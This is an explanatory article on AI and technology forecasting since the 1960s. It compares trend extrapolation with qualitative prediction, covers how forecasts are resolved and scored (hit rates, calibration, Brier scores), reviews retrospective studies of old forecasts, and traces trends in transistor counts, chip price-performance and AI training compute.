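# Trend Extrapolation and Qualitative Prediction in AI Forecasting: The Record Since the 1960s

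## The two kinds of forecast and how they are scored

AI forecasting tries to predict what artificial intelligence will be able to do, when, and how it will affect work and society. Governments, companies and researchers use these forecasts to decide what to fund, build or regulate. The practice grew out of technology forecasting, which became a structured discipline after the Second World War because the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter militarily, according to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010). Since the 1960s, people have forecast AI in two main ways. Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past values of a measured quantity, such as computing speed or a test score, and extends the curve. Qualitative prediction uses judgement to state in words that a machine will have some ability, that a product will exist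 or that society will change.

Two forecasts from the mid-1960s show the difference. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, considered how many components a chip should have to make each component as cheap as possible. That number was then about 50 and had been doubling roughly every year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1964, the research corporation RAND finished polling 82 experts about the next fifty years, in four rounds of questionnaires. The forecast for 1984 in its *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) included "automatic translating machines".

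Anyone could check Moore's forecast of 65,000 components per chip against the chips of 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore said in 1975 that the industry had met the projection. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings over the decade where Moore had forecast ten, so the two verdicts differ by about a factor of two. A disagreement about translating machines can't be measured without first deciding how well a machine has to translate, between which languages and for whom. RAND's science panel specified none of this when it considered "automated language translators", and the automation panel's version of the item added only "correct grammar".

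Moore's article also contains forecasts of the other kind. It predicts home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment, but gives no dates for them.

### Method and target

Forecasts differ in method (a fitted trend or judgement) and in target (a number or an event). Any method can be used with any target, but people often confuse the two distinctions.

| | Target: a number | Target: an event |
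|---|---|---|
| **Method: fitted trend** | The length of task that AI will complete at the end of 2026, from its past doubling time | The arrival of human-level AI, from the same doubling time |
| **Method: judgement** | Forecasters' estimates, in a 2022 tournament, of future AI test scores | A computer as world chess champion within ten years (1957) |

The top row uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra (2026) extrapolated past growth to somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026, then raised the figure to 24 hours because recent growth looked faster than the long-run trend. Many published extrapolations also adjust a trend by judgement. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) instead uses the trend to predict an event, treating the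 current growth rate as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, is about three years away.

The tournament in the bottom row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, estimated scores on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. Language models then scored well above the estimates. The chess forecast comes from a 1957 lecture by Herbert Simon, who made it with Allen Newell; both were founders of AI research. They also predicted that within ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics valued, and most psychological theories would take the form of computer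 programs "or of qualitative statements". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints all four predictions. Simon and Newell had a handful of working programs to go on, several of which could play rudimentary chess, but no series of measurements.

A trend extrapolation is any forecast made by extending a fitted curve, whether it predicts a component count or the date of AGI. A qualitative prediction relies on judgement and has a target described in words. An expert's guess at a test score is neither, because it relies on judgement but its target is a number. Such guesses are still valuable evidence, because a fitted curve can be used to forecast the same score and the two forecasts can then be compared. Scenarios, which are connected written accounts of how events could unfold, usually draw on both extrapolation and qualitative prediction.

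### The arithmetic of a trend

Most trends in computing are exponential: the quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. If it doubles every *d* months and stands at x₀ today, its value after *t* months is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d)

Taking logarithms to base 2 turns this into log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/d, the equation of a straight line with slope 1/d. Forecasters therefore plot such data on a logarithmic axis, where equal steps upward multiply the quantity by the same factor, and extend the line.

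*Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates that the time horizon doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, it grows about 3.3-fold in a year (2^(12/7)), nearly 11-fold in two years and about 380-fold in five.

Small changes in *d* have a large effect over five years. METR's unrounded estimate is 196 days, or about six and a half months, and using it instead of seven months raises the five-year multiple from 380 to about 635. Fitting the line only to models released since 2023 shortens the doubling time to 131 days and raises the multiple to more than 15,000. A forecaster has to judge where the data should begin, even when everything after that is calculation.

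To get a date instead of a value, the forecaster solves the same equation for time: t = d · log₂(x*/x₀), where x* is the target. A hundredfold rise takes 6.6 doublings, which is nearly four years at 7 months each and under two and a half years at 131 days. Because the date depends on the logarithm of the target, it is not very sensitive to errors in the target. Setting the target ten times too low makes the date 3.3 doublings too early, or 23 months at the slower rate. If the doubling time is wrong, the error in the date grows in proportion to how far ahead the forecast reaches.

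Extrapolation assumes that whatever drove past growth will continue to drive it, and the National Research Council warns that it becomes much less meaningful when the drivers change. In 1964, RAND considered trend projections "fairly reliable" five to ten years ahead but saw no way to avoid intuition beyond that. Moore had drawn a line through five points from 1959 to 1964 and extended it by a decade. In 1975, with data from newer chips, he slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years.

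### From computing power to social effects

People usually care about component counts or time horizons because they want to know whether a machine will be able to do a given job, whether anyone will sell such a machine, and what will happen to the people who do the job now. Getting from a measured trend to those answers can take several steps, from computing power to test scores, then to abilities, products and social effects. For each step, a forecaster needs a conversion assumption, which turns a trend value into a claim about what AI can do or what will change in the world.

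Each link rests on a different assumption. Forecasting test scores from computing power requires assuming that more computation will keep raising scores at the same rate as before. Inferring an ability from a score requires assuming that the test represents the real task, which may be longer, messier and harder to mark. An ability becomes a product only if somebody can make it reliable and cheap enough to sell, and a product changes society only if people adopt it and rearrange their work around it.

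Chess is the classic case of a failed conversion from a measurable milestone to a claim about general intelligence. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) reports, from histories of the field, that many early AI researchers believed a program able to play great chess would have reached the core of human intellect. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it did not have general intelligence. A forecaster who shared the researchers' belief could have predicted the date of that win exactly and still been wrong about what it would mean.

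Simon was more careful about the effects of automation on jobs than his reputation suggests. In 1960 he wrote that machines would within twenty years be capable "of doing any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep the jobs in which their relative advantage was greatest, such as work in rough physical surroundings and face-to-face services. He therefore forecast the ability without forecasting mass unemployment. The effects on jobs are also hard to measure. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, points out that a business may design a new kind of restaurant that suits automation instead of automating an existing one, and a question about the "percentage of labour automated" then has no clear answer.

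### Resolution: deciding whether a forecast came true

Scoring a forecast begins with resolution, which means deciding by a stated rule whether it came true. During their study, RAND's researchers reworded an item for the automation panel that was hard to resolve. It concerned computing machines becoming the most significant source of intelligence on earth. They replaced this with a machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and later specified that "understands" meant only the ability to respond to printed questions. After the first change, the median forecast was 1995 and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. After the second, the median was 1990 and the middle half ran from 1984 to 2000. Some of the narrowing would have happened anyway, because the experts saw one another's answers between rounds. The new wording gave later readers something to check,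 but it made a much smaller claim, because a machine could pass IQ tests without being the most significant source of intelligence on earth.

Forecasters still use at least five definitions of "human-level AGI", according to Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin. Quantities need clear definitions too. For example, a count of FLOP, the arithmetic operations a computer performs, depends on the precision of the numbers and on whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two.

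A forecast can also get the event right and the date wrong. Simon and Newell gave a computer ten years to become chess champion, and it took thirty years longer than that. A sensible grader records both whether the event happened and how far off the date was, since a single verdict can be very odd. Mullins (2018), in a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, read every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. One from 1975 described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. Mullins marked it wrong by 13 years, because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives this as one of several reasons for not relying on the study's results.

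### Hit rates, calibration and the Brier score

The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of forecasts that came true. It is hard to interpret without knowing how confident the forecaster was. A 50% hit rate is poor for someone who was 90% sure of each prediction but respectable for someone who was 50% sure. Older forecasts seldom include a percentage, and words are a poor substitute. Open Philanthropy recounts that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion a "fair chance" of success, and the man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

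Forecasts stated as probabilities can be tested for calibration, meaning that about 70% of the events a forecaster gave a 70% chance should happen. The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored political experts this way over many years. In his results, published in 2005, their probabilities missed the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on questions one or two years out and 16 points on questions mostly three to five years out. Numerical forecasts can be tested for calibration too. Cotra's estimate of 24 hours came with a range of about 15 to 40 hours, with a one-in-five chance that the true value would be below it and a one-in-five chance that it would be above. Over many such forecasts, the true value should fall within the range three times in five.

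The Brier score measures both calibration and willingness to commit. For a yes-or-no question, it is (p − o)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A forecaster's overall score is the average, and lower is better. Suppose Simon had put 90% on a computer chess champion by 1967. That did not happen, so his score would be 0.9² = 0.81. A sceptic who said 20% would have scored 0.04. If the sceptic had also put 20% on something that did happen, that forecast would have scored 0.64, for an average of 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 of somebody who answers 50% to everything.

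Forecasters get the best expected score under this rule by stating the probability they believe. If an event's true chance is *q*, the expected score for stating *p* is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p = q. The second term is the uncertainty of the question itself, which no skill can remove. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and approaches zero for near-certainties.

### What distorts a track record

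Because of that second term, forecasters can score well on easy questions without much skill. Sempere cites a Brier score of 0.07 for experts who forecast slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead, but someone who knew only that such events happen about 8% of the time, and said 8% every time, would also score 0.07. Interpreting a score requires a baseline, such as the score of a naive forecast on the same questions, and Open Philanthropy found that past long-range exercises rarely supply one.

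Forecasting "no change" is easy and tempting, and it scores well until a change comes. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. In every quiet year, a forecaster who says 0% scores slightly better than one who says 2%. If the catastrophe happens once in fifty years, their squared errors add up to 1.00 and 0.98 respectively. The forecaster who had the risk exactly right wins by only 0.02, and leads only after the catastrophe happens. This matters for AI, where a sudden jump in ability may be rare and also the thing most worth foreseeing.

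Vague forecasts also distort a record because the grader fills in the missing standard. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a RAND retrospective on its own 1964 study, lists automated translators among the predictions that came true. They did exist by 2020, but the study had predicted them for 1984, and the article does not mention that date. Simon and Newell's theorem prediction has the same weakness, since whether it came true depends on what a judge calls "important".

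Forecasts also influence what they forecast. Moore's law became a target that chip companies worked to meet, and the Computer History Museum describes it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Its success is therefore weaker evidence for extrapolation than it seems. A warning can have the opposite effect by prompting people to prevent what it predicts.

People also remember forecasts selectively. Those who think long-range forecasting works quote the prescient cases, and those who think it hopeless quote the absurd ones. Absurd forecasts about AI are often repeated, but Muehlhauser checked the original sources and found a good deal of exaggeration in later accounts, along with real overoptimism between 1956 and 1973. The most quoted line, a 1970 promise in *Life* magazine of a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years", is attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who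 denied having said it and wrote a rebuttal. The same article misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Less dramatic opinions stopped being quoted. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% expected human-level machines to take more than fifty years, and only 27% expected them within twenty.

Collecting forecasts systematically helps only if the collection is broad. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of one widely used set of dated predictions of human-level AI came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

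## What scored collections of old technology forecasts show

Grading a whole collection of forecasts, including the misses, helps correct for selective memory. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions Americans made in those decades with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were in the process of doing so. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and specialists in a technology predicted it no better than other people. Forecasters were significantly worse at predicting a technology's effects than at predicting the technology itself.

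People who have scored old technology forecasts agree a good deal about which kinds do better. But the success rates they report range from under 10% to nearly 90%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what they counted as a success.

### *The Year 2000*

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967) lists 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how eight panelists from industry and universities graded the list. Working independently, they rated each item from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that a good prediction had come true and 3 meant that the innovation had not happened yet but still might. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. Under this strict rule, an item rated 2 by six panelists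 and 3 by the other two would average 2.25 and count as inaccurate, even though three-quarters of the panel thought it had come true.

About 45 of the 100 passed. Cheap high-capacity communication and "pervasive business use of computers" were among the best-rated items, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst. Albright also sorted the list into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with about half or less in every other field. Albright argued that accurate long-range forecasts were possible in computers and communication because anyone could see in 1967 that the equipment was steadily becoming more capable and cheaper. Kahn and Wiener had stated their forecasts in words, but those in this field had a measurable trend behind them.

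The forecasts in one book can suggest that explanation but aren't enough to test it. The 80% is also based on few cases. A hundred forecasts across nine fields averages about eleven per field, and in a field of that size, changing two verdicts would move the score by 18 points.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, accepted Albright's grades and asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list, which is ambiguous. But they also listed 25 "less likely" possibilities and gave them odds between five to one against and five to one on, or 17% to 83%, so they must have put the 100 "very likely" items above 83%. If they put 90% on each and 45 came true, their Brier score was 0.45, well above the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Muehlhauser calls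 this extreme overconfidence. He also notes that the list lacks a baseline, such as a 1967 poll of other experts on the same items. A baseline matters because some of the forecasts, such as business use of computers, were safe ones.

The futurist Andy Hines, puzzled by the book's low score, graded the 100 items himself and found that 49% had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% had come close. Counting both groups as correct, as a generous grader might, gives 74%, compared with the 45% that Albright's panel gave the same list. Carie Mullins, who also required events to happen near the predicted date in her study of long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy, checked 32 forecasts from the book and judged 12 of them (37.5%) correct.

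### Comparing methods

Kahn and Wiener's list can't show whether another method would have done better. The Tauri Group, a consultancy where Mullins worked, compared methods directly. In 2011 it checked about 300 technology forecasts to give the US Defense Department a baseline for judging new forecasting techniques. Each forecast named a year, and the group counted it as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span on either side of that year, so a ten-year forecast could miss by up to three years.

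*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared nine attributes of forecasts and found that only method and time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) cites success rates of 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones.

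Fye and colleagues also found that the events experts forecast were the most likely to happen at some point, while quantitative methods predicted timing most accurately. Expert forecasts will therefore score better when graders ignore dates than when graders require the dates to be right.

The Tauri Group extended the work in 2012. According to the website New Space Economy, its analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055. Forecasts based on numerical trends again did best, and six of the eight methods did better than random guessing.

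Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study for Open Philanthropy, has the fullest published figures by method. It covers only forecasts made ten or more years ahead, and includes population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources as well as technology. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and could verify 435. About 35% of the forecasts passed under the same 30% rule.

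| Method | Verified forecasts | On time | Happened at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend | 80 | 48% | 67% |
| Qualitative trend | 37 | 41% | 69% |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 59% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 50% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 33% |

The "happened at all" column leaves out a dozen forecasts that missed by more than 23 years, because Mullins excluded them from the statistical tests. The table also omits two small categories with a total of 15 forecasts.

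Forecasters who extended numerical trends did significantly better than those who wrote scenarios or polled experts, but not significantly better than those who used models or followed the direction of a trend without calculating it. The seven-point gap between the two kinds of trend forecast could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31).

The last two columns are also evidence against the division of labour that Fye and colleagues described. Only a third of the events the experts forecast had happened at all, half the rate for the trend methods. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from RAND's 1964 study, so the row reflects little more than one set of experts and the way RAND worded its questions. One RAND item predicted that armies would use a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. The bazooka had entered service in 1942, so Mullins's team assumed that RAND meant something else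 and had to guess what.

Mullins found no effect of horizon. Forecasts for ten years ahead succeeded 34% of the time, those for 11 to 20 years 33%, and longer ones 36%. This is partly because the 30% rule allows a ten-year forecast to miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast to miss by nine. Since success rates stayed level under that rule, errors in years grew with the horizon. The earlier study, which covered only technology, used the same rule but found a steep fall in success at longer horizons, so the two results conflict.

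Mullins also concludes that every method beat an uninformed guess, which the study puts at 21%, but expert opinion scored 17% in the tests. The study tested whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, and a method that passes that test may still be no better than guessing. Open Philanthropy was also unconvinced by the study's model of a random guess.

### Military forecasts for 2020

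Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, found much better results at long range. They collected 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, which ranged from a think-tank report to a novel by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged the statements in their own fields, with at least four judges for each statement, and could give partial credit. A statement counted as true if by 2020 somebody in any technologically advanced country had a fully tested system, offered one for sale or had one in use, even experimentally.

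The average score was 0.76. Kott and Perconti report from the same verdicts that 81% of the statements earned at least half credit, and that 89% pointed to a direction of research that had advanced and was still being pursued in 2018.

Most of the difference between this 76% and Fye and colleagues' 14% probably comes from the scoring rules. A weapon forecast for 2020 that appeared in 2005 is a hit under Kott and Perconti's rule and a miss under the 30% rule. Kott and Perconti also chose statements specific enough to judge and removed the forecasters' caveats. If a forecaster had written that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough progress in research, they graded the claim that it would be available. This makes the forecasters look bolder than they were and probably lowered their scores.

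As Albright had found, scores varied by subject. Kott and Perconti compared 38 statements about gathering, processing and disrupting information with 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection. The first group averaged 0.87 and the second 0.65, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The mix of authors accounts for a little of the difference. The lowest-scoring category was weapons fired at visible targets, with nine statements. One forecaster said that aircraft would not carry lasers or electromagnetic guns, and others said that they would. At least two of the nine statements had to be wrong.

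### Grading individual futurists

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-run future of AI, commissioned the group Arb Research to grade the predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He reasoned that if these writers could predict well fifty years ahead, today's long-range forecasts of superintelligent AI would deserve more weight. Arb spent about eight person-weeks on the work, giving 2 points to a clearly right prediction, 1 to an ambiguous case or near miss and 0 to a clearly wrong one.

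In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used a language model to repeat a small part of Arb's scoring, applying the same scale to an article that Asimov wrote for the *Toronto Star*. Arb had found 14 predictions in the article and the model found 15. Ten of these matched, and the model gave seven of them the same score as Arb. Spicer had already adjusted the instructions to bring the model's harsher grades closer to Arb's. The model's count of predictions also ranged from 12 to 17 between runs. Some of the difference arises because a passage about space travel, for example, can be counted as one prediction or four. Splitting a passage raises the author's percentage of correct predictions if the passage is right and lowers it if the passage is wrong.

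A single word can also decide a forecast's grade. Hines (2009), in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, graded 107 forecasts about the world of 2025 that he and two colleagues had published in 1997. He failed the forecast that machines' learning would "mimic or surpass" human learning because it needed both, and he thought only "mimic" was on track. He also failed the forecast that totally automated factories would be common, because of the word "common". He was more lenient with the forecast that energy use per person in rich countries would fall to 66% of its 1990 level. Hines conceded that this would not happen if present trends continued, but he marked it "on track" because he expected public attitudes to change. He has since put the collection's accuracy at about 67%. Because he did the 2009 grading 16 years before the forecasts fell due, many of his marks were predictions of how the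 forecasts would turn out.

The widest disagreement concerns the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, who has published predictions with target dates since 1990. His supporters often repeat a tally of 147 predictions in which 115 were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two, for a combined 86%. Hines reports the same claim as 78% "dead on", which counts only the 115, and 3% wrong. A sceptic marked an archived Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, which one supporter had cited for the 86%, and arrived at 7%.

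Leniency about dates explains little of the gap, because dropping all 12 near misses only lowers 86% to 78%. The remaining 71 points must come from differences in how the graders read, divided and selected the predictions. With so wide a gap, neither figure is much use as a measure of Kurzweil's accuracy. A high score can also mean little, since the same sceptic gave 100% to the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly made very conservative predictions and bet against other people's rash ones.

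Kurzweil's record matters to the comparison of methods because he forecasts by extending exponential trends, often to events described in words. In a 2001 essay, for example, he wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. But life expectancy was then rising by about 0.3 years a year worldwide and about 0.2 in the United States, and the growth was not speeding up. If he had fitted a curve to the actual series, his forecast would have been much more modest. Poor results from a famous extrapolator are therefore weak evidence against extrapolation, and better evidence that people call things trends without measuring them.

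### Did the method make the difference?

The finding that quantitative forecasts beat qualitative ones comes from comparing existing forecasts. The forecasters had chosen their own methods and subjects, and the graders could not assign the same question to both methods, so forecasts that differed in the trait being compared also differed in other ways.

| Study | What they compared | What stayed the same | What else varied |
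|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | Nine fields | Authors, year, deadline | Wording and difficulty |
| Fye and colleagues | Method, horizon and seven other attributes | Rule for a hit | Authors and documents |
| Mullins | Method, subject and horizon | Rule for a hit | Authors and documents |
| Kott and Perconti | Information and physical technologies | Deadline, rule for a hit | Authors and wording |

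Trend forecasters may have had easier subjects. In Mullins's sample, economic forecasts did worst, at 18%. Scenario writers made just over half of these 91 forecasts and trend forecasters made a tenth. Economic forecasts made up more than a third of all scenario forecasts, but only about one in nine trend forecasts. Half of the trend forecasts were United Nations projections of urban and rural population, and population forecasts did best of the six subjects, at 41%. The difference in subjects therefore explains some of the scenario writers' lower score.

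Success rates varied at least as much between source documents as between methods. The UN's food and agriculture projections, its population projections, and NASA's *Outlook for Space* are all quantitative trend forecasts in Mullins's classification, but their success rates were 20% (10 forecasts), 42.5%, and 68% (28 forecasts) respectively. The gap between the highest and lowest is 48 points, while quantitative trends averaged only 18 points above scenarios.

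The fairest comparison in the data is between two NASA documents about space from the 1970s. *Outlook for Space* used numerical trends, and 19 of its 28 forecasts (68%) succeeded. *A Forecast of Space Technology* used qualitative trends, and 15 of its 37 forecasts (41%) succeeded. Because the organisation, period and broad subject were the same, the 27-point gap is the best evidence in the study that calculating a trend helps. However, it comes from only two documents, and their forecasts were about different events.

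Clearer wording may not explain the success of the trend forecasts, because they were not the clearest ones, at least among the forecasts that Mullins's team could verify. A forecast with a number in it ought to be easier to mark, but when the team rated how much they had to interpret each forecast in order to check it, they reported at least moderate interpretation for 79% of the forecasts in *Outlook for Space*. The figure was only about 44% for its qualitative companion and 46% for the RAND experts. These ratings cover only the verified forecasts, which were 57% of the assessable total. They exclude forecasts too vague to verify and precise ones for which nobody had kept the data.

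Shorter horizons might explain some of the gap between methods in the earlier study, where horizon mattered a great deal, but they can't explain it in Mullins's study, where horizon made no difference.

The evidence is stronger for the remaining explanation, that computing is an unusually steady field. Albright judged about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts correct, against half or less in other fields, though the two men made all the forecasts in the same year and for the same deadline. They also relied on words and judgement in every field, so a difference in method does not explain the gap. Kott and Perconti also found computing forecasts more accurate, scoring 0.87 against 0.65, in a set written by different people thirty years later. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, though their data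 did not explain why. Together, these studies suggest that whether a technology was advancing steadily mattered at least as much as whether the forecaster did any arithmetic. This also fits the small gap between Mullins's two kinds of trend forecast.

Albright's explanation, that computing forecasts did better because trends in cost and capability were visible, remains a hypothesis. Kott and Perconti agree with the pattern but call its causes "far from obvious" and suggest that the maturity of the technologies may matter. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether forecasts based on steady trends outside computing did as well. The evidence in Mullins's sample is mixed. Energy and agriculture forecasters of the 1970s and 1980s also had long statistical series, but only a third of one energy study's forecasts and a fifth of the UN agriculture projections succeeded.

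All these studies grade only the predictions forecasters made and ignore the developments they failed to mention, an omission that matters in a field as surprising as AI. Under every grading rule described here, a futurist who made ten safe, correct predictions but missed the most important invention of the period would score 100%. Kott and Perconti consider a missed technology as serious as a wrong forecast, because a country that doesn't foresee a weapon may face it in an enemy's hands.

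## Computing power, its price and the compute used in training

Old forecasts did best in computing. The best-known computing trend is the growth in the number of components on a chip, which Gordon Moore extrapolated in 1965. Forecasters have also extrapolated trends in the speed of chips, the amount of computing a dollar buys and the amount of computing companies use to train AI models. Some of these quantities grew steadily for decades, while growth in others slowed sharply within a few years of the forecast.

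### Components, clock speed and price

Moore expected a yearly doubling in the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. Adding components to a chip spreads the price of its package over more of them, but a chip with too many is likely to contain a defect that ruins it.

In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Gordon Moore attributed the growth in components per chip to larger chips, smaller components and designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. He judged that little wasted surface remained, so he expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by about 1980. Refitting the curve would not have predicted this slowdown, because the data up to 1975 still lay close to his original line.

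The slower rate lasted. The table compares the transistor counts of five processors with two lines that both start at 2,300 transistors in 1971, the count for Intel's first microprocessor.

| Year | Chip | Actual transistors | Doubling every two years | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Intel 386 | 275,000 | 294,000 | 38 million |
| 1993 | Intel Pentium | 3.1 million | 4.7 million | 9.6 billion |
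| 2000 | Intel Pentium 4 | 42 million | 53 million | 1.2 trillion |
| 2006 | Intel Core 2 Duo | 291 million | 426 million | 79 trillion |
| 2022 | Nvidia H100 | 80 billion | 109 billion | 5 billion billion |

The line that assumes doubling every two years is never more than about 50% too high. Moore didn't extend yearly doubling beyond 1975, but a forecast that did would have been about 65 million times too high by 2022.

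Manufacturers achieved this close match partly by making chips larger. Intel's 1971 chip covered about 12 square millimetres and the H100 covers 814, which accounts for about 6 of the 25 doublings in transistor count between them. Transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 2.7 years. Chips can hardly grow any larger, since the machines that print them expose at most about 860 square millimetres at once. Manufacturers now put several chips in one package instead, so whether Moore's law is on schedule depends partly on whether the package counts as one chip.

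The trend in clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, did not hold as well. For about three decades, smaller transistors switched faster and needed less voltage, so designers could raise the speed without making chips much hotter. The industry's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) projected speeds of almost 29 GHz by 2016. But around 2005 the voltage stopped falling, because transistors that work at lower voltages leak more current, and in 2016 desktop processors ran at 4 to 5 GHz. The projection was about six times too high, while transistor counts stayed close to Moore's line. In 2001, Pat Gelsinger of Intel also extrapolated existing trends and found that by 2010 chips would produce as much heat for their size as a rocket nozzle. He used this absurd result to argue that chip design would have to change.

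In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu studied 470 graphics processors, the type of chip on which most AI runs. They found that price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. Clock speeds had stalled just before 2006, but graphics processors perform thousands of calculations side by side, so their designers could use extra transistors without running them faster.

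Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a nonprofit research institute, estimates that the price-performance of AI chips has improved by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. But it was nearly flat through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecaster who fitted a line in mid-2024 to the previous eighteen months would have expected almost no progress.

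### Trends outside computing

If steady improvement is unique to computing, Moore's success is weak evidence for trend extrapolation in general. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested the method on costs and production volumes for 62 technologies, many of them chemicals, energy technologies and electronics. The researchers used hindcasting: for each technology, they fitted a formula to the data up to some past year, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They then repeated this from other starting years.

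"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" (2013) compared six formulas for forecasting the cost of technologies. The most accurate was Wright's law, which comes from aircraft manufacture in the 1930s and states that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, came close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production of these technologies also tended to grow exponentially. If investment in AI chips slowed, their cost would keep falling at the same yearly rate under Moore's law but more slowly under Wright's.

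Errors grew with the horizon in a regular way, and Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how large they should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount plus a random surprise, whose typical size is σ. Suppose a forecaster estimates the average from the last *m* yearly changes and forecasts *τ* years ahead. In the simplest version of the model, the expected squared error is

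σ² (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the surprises of the next *τ* years, which partly cancel out. The second comes from the error in the estimated average, which recurs every year. When the forecast covers more years than the data, the second term is larger.

For example, if σ is 0.2 (yearly surprises are typically about 20%) and the average is estimated from five yearly changes, the typical error is a factor of about 1.2 one year ahead, 3 ten years ahead and more than 7 twenty years ahead.

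Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, using five-year windows and horizons of up to 20 years. The errors were somewhat larger than the simple formula gives, because surprises in neighbouring years tended to be in the same direction. After they corrected for this and scaled each error by the technology's own σ, errors from all the technologies followed nearly the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore estimate the likely error in an extrapolated cost in advance, for computing and for other technologies.

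The sample favours extrapolation, though, because Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that had clearly improved. Their result shows that an established decline in cost tends to continue at a roughly predictable rate, but not how many new technologies will have such a decline.

### The 2018 estimate of training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. Some forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive compare training compute with estimates of the brain's computing power, and scenarios such as *AI 2027* include projections of it, so an error in its estimated growth rate causes errors in many other forecasts.

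In *AI and Compute*, an analysis for OpenAI, Amodei and Hernandez (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It rose more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, whereas doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold rise. Amodei and Hernandez thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, but they expected cost to limit it eventually.

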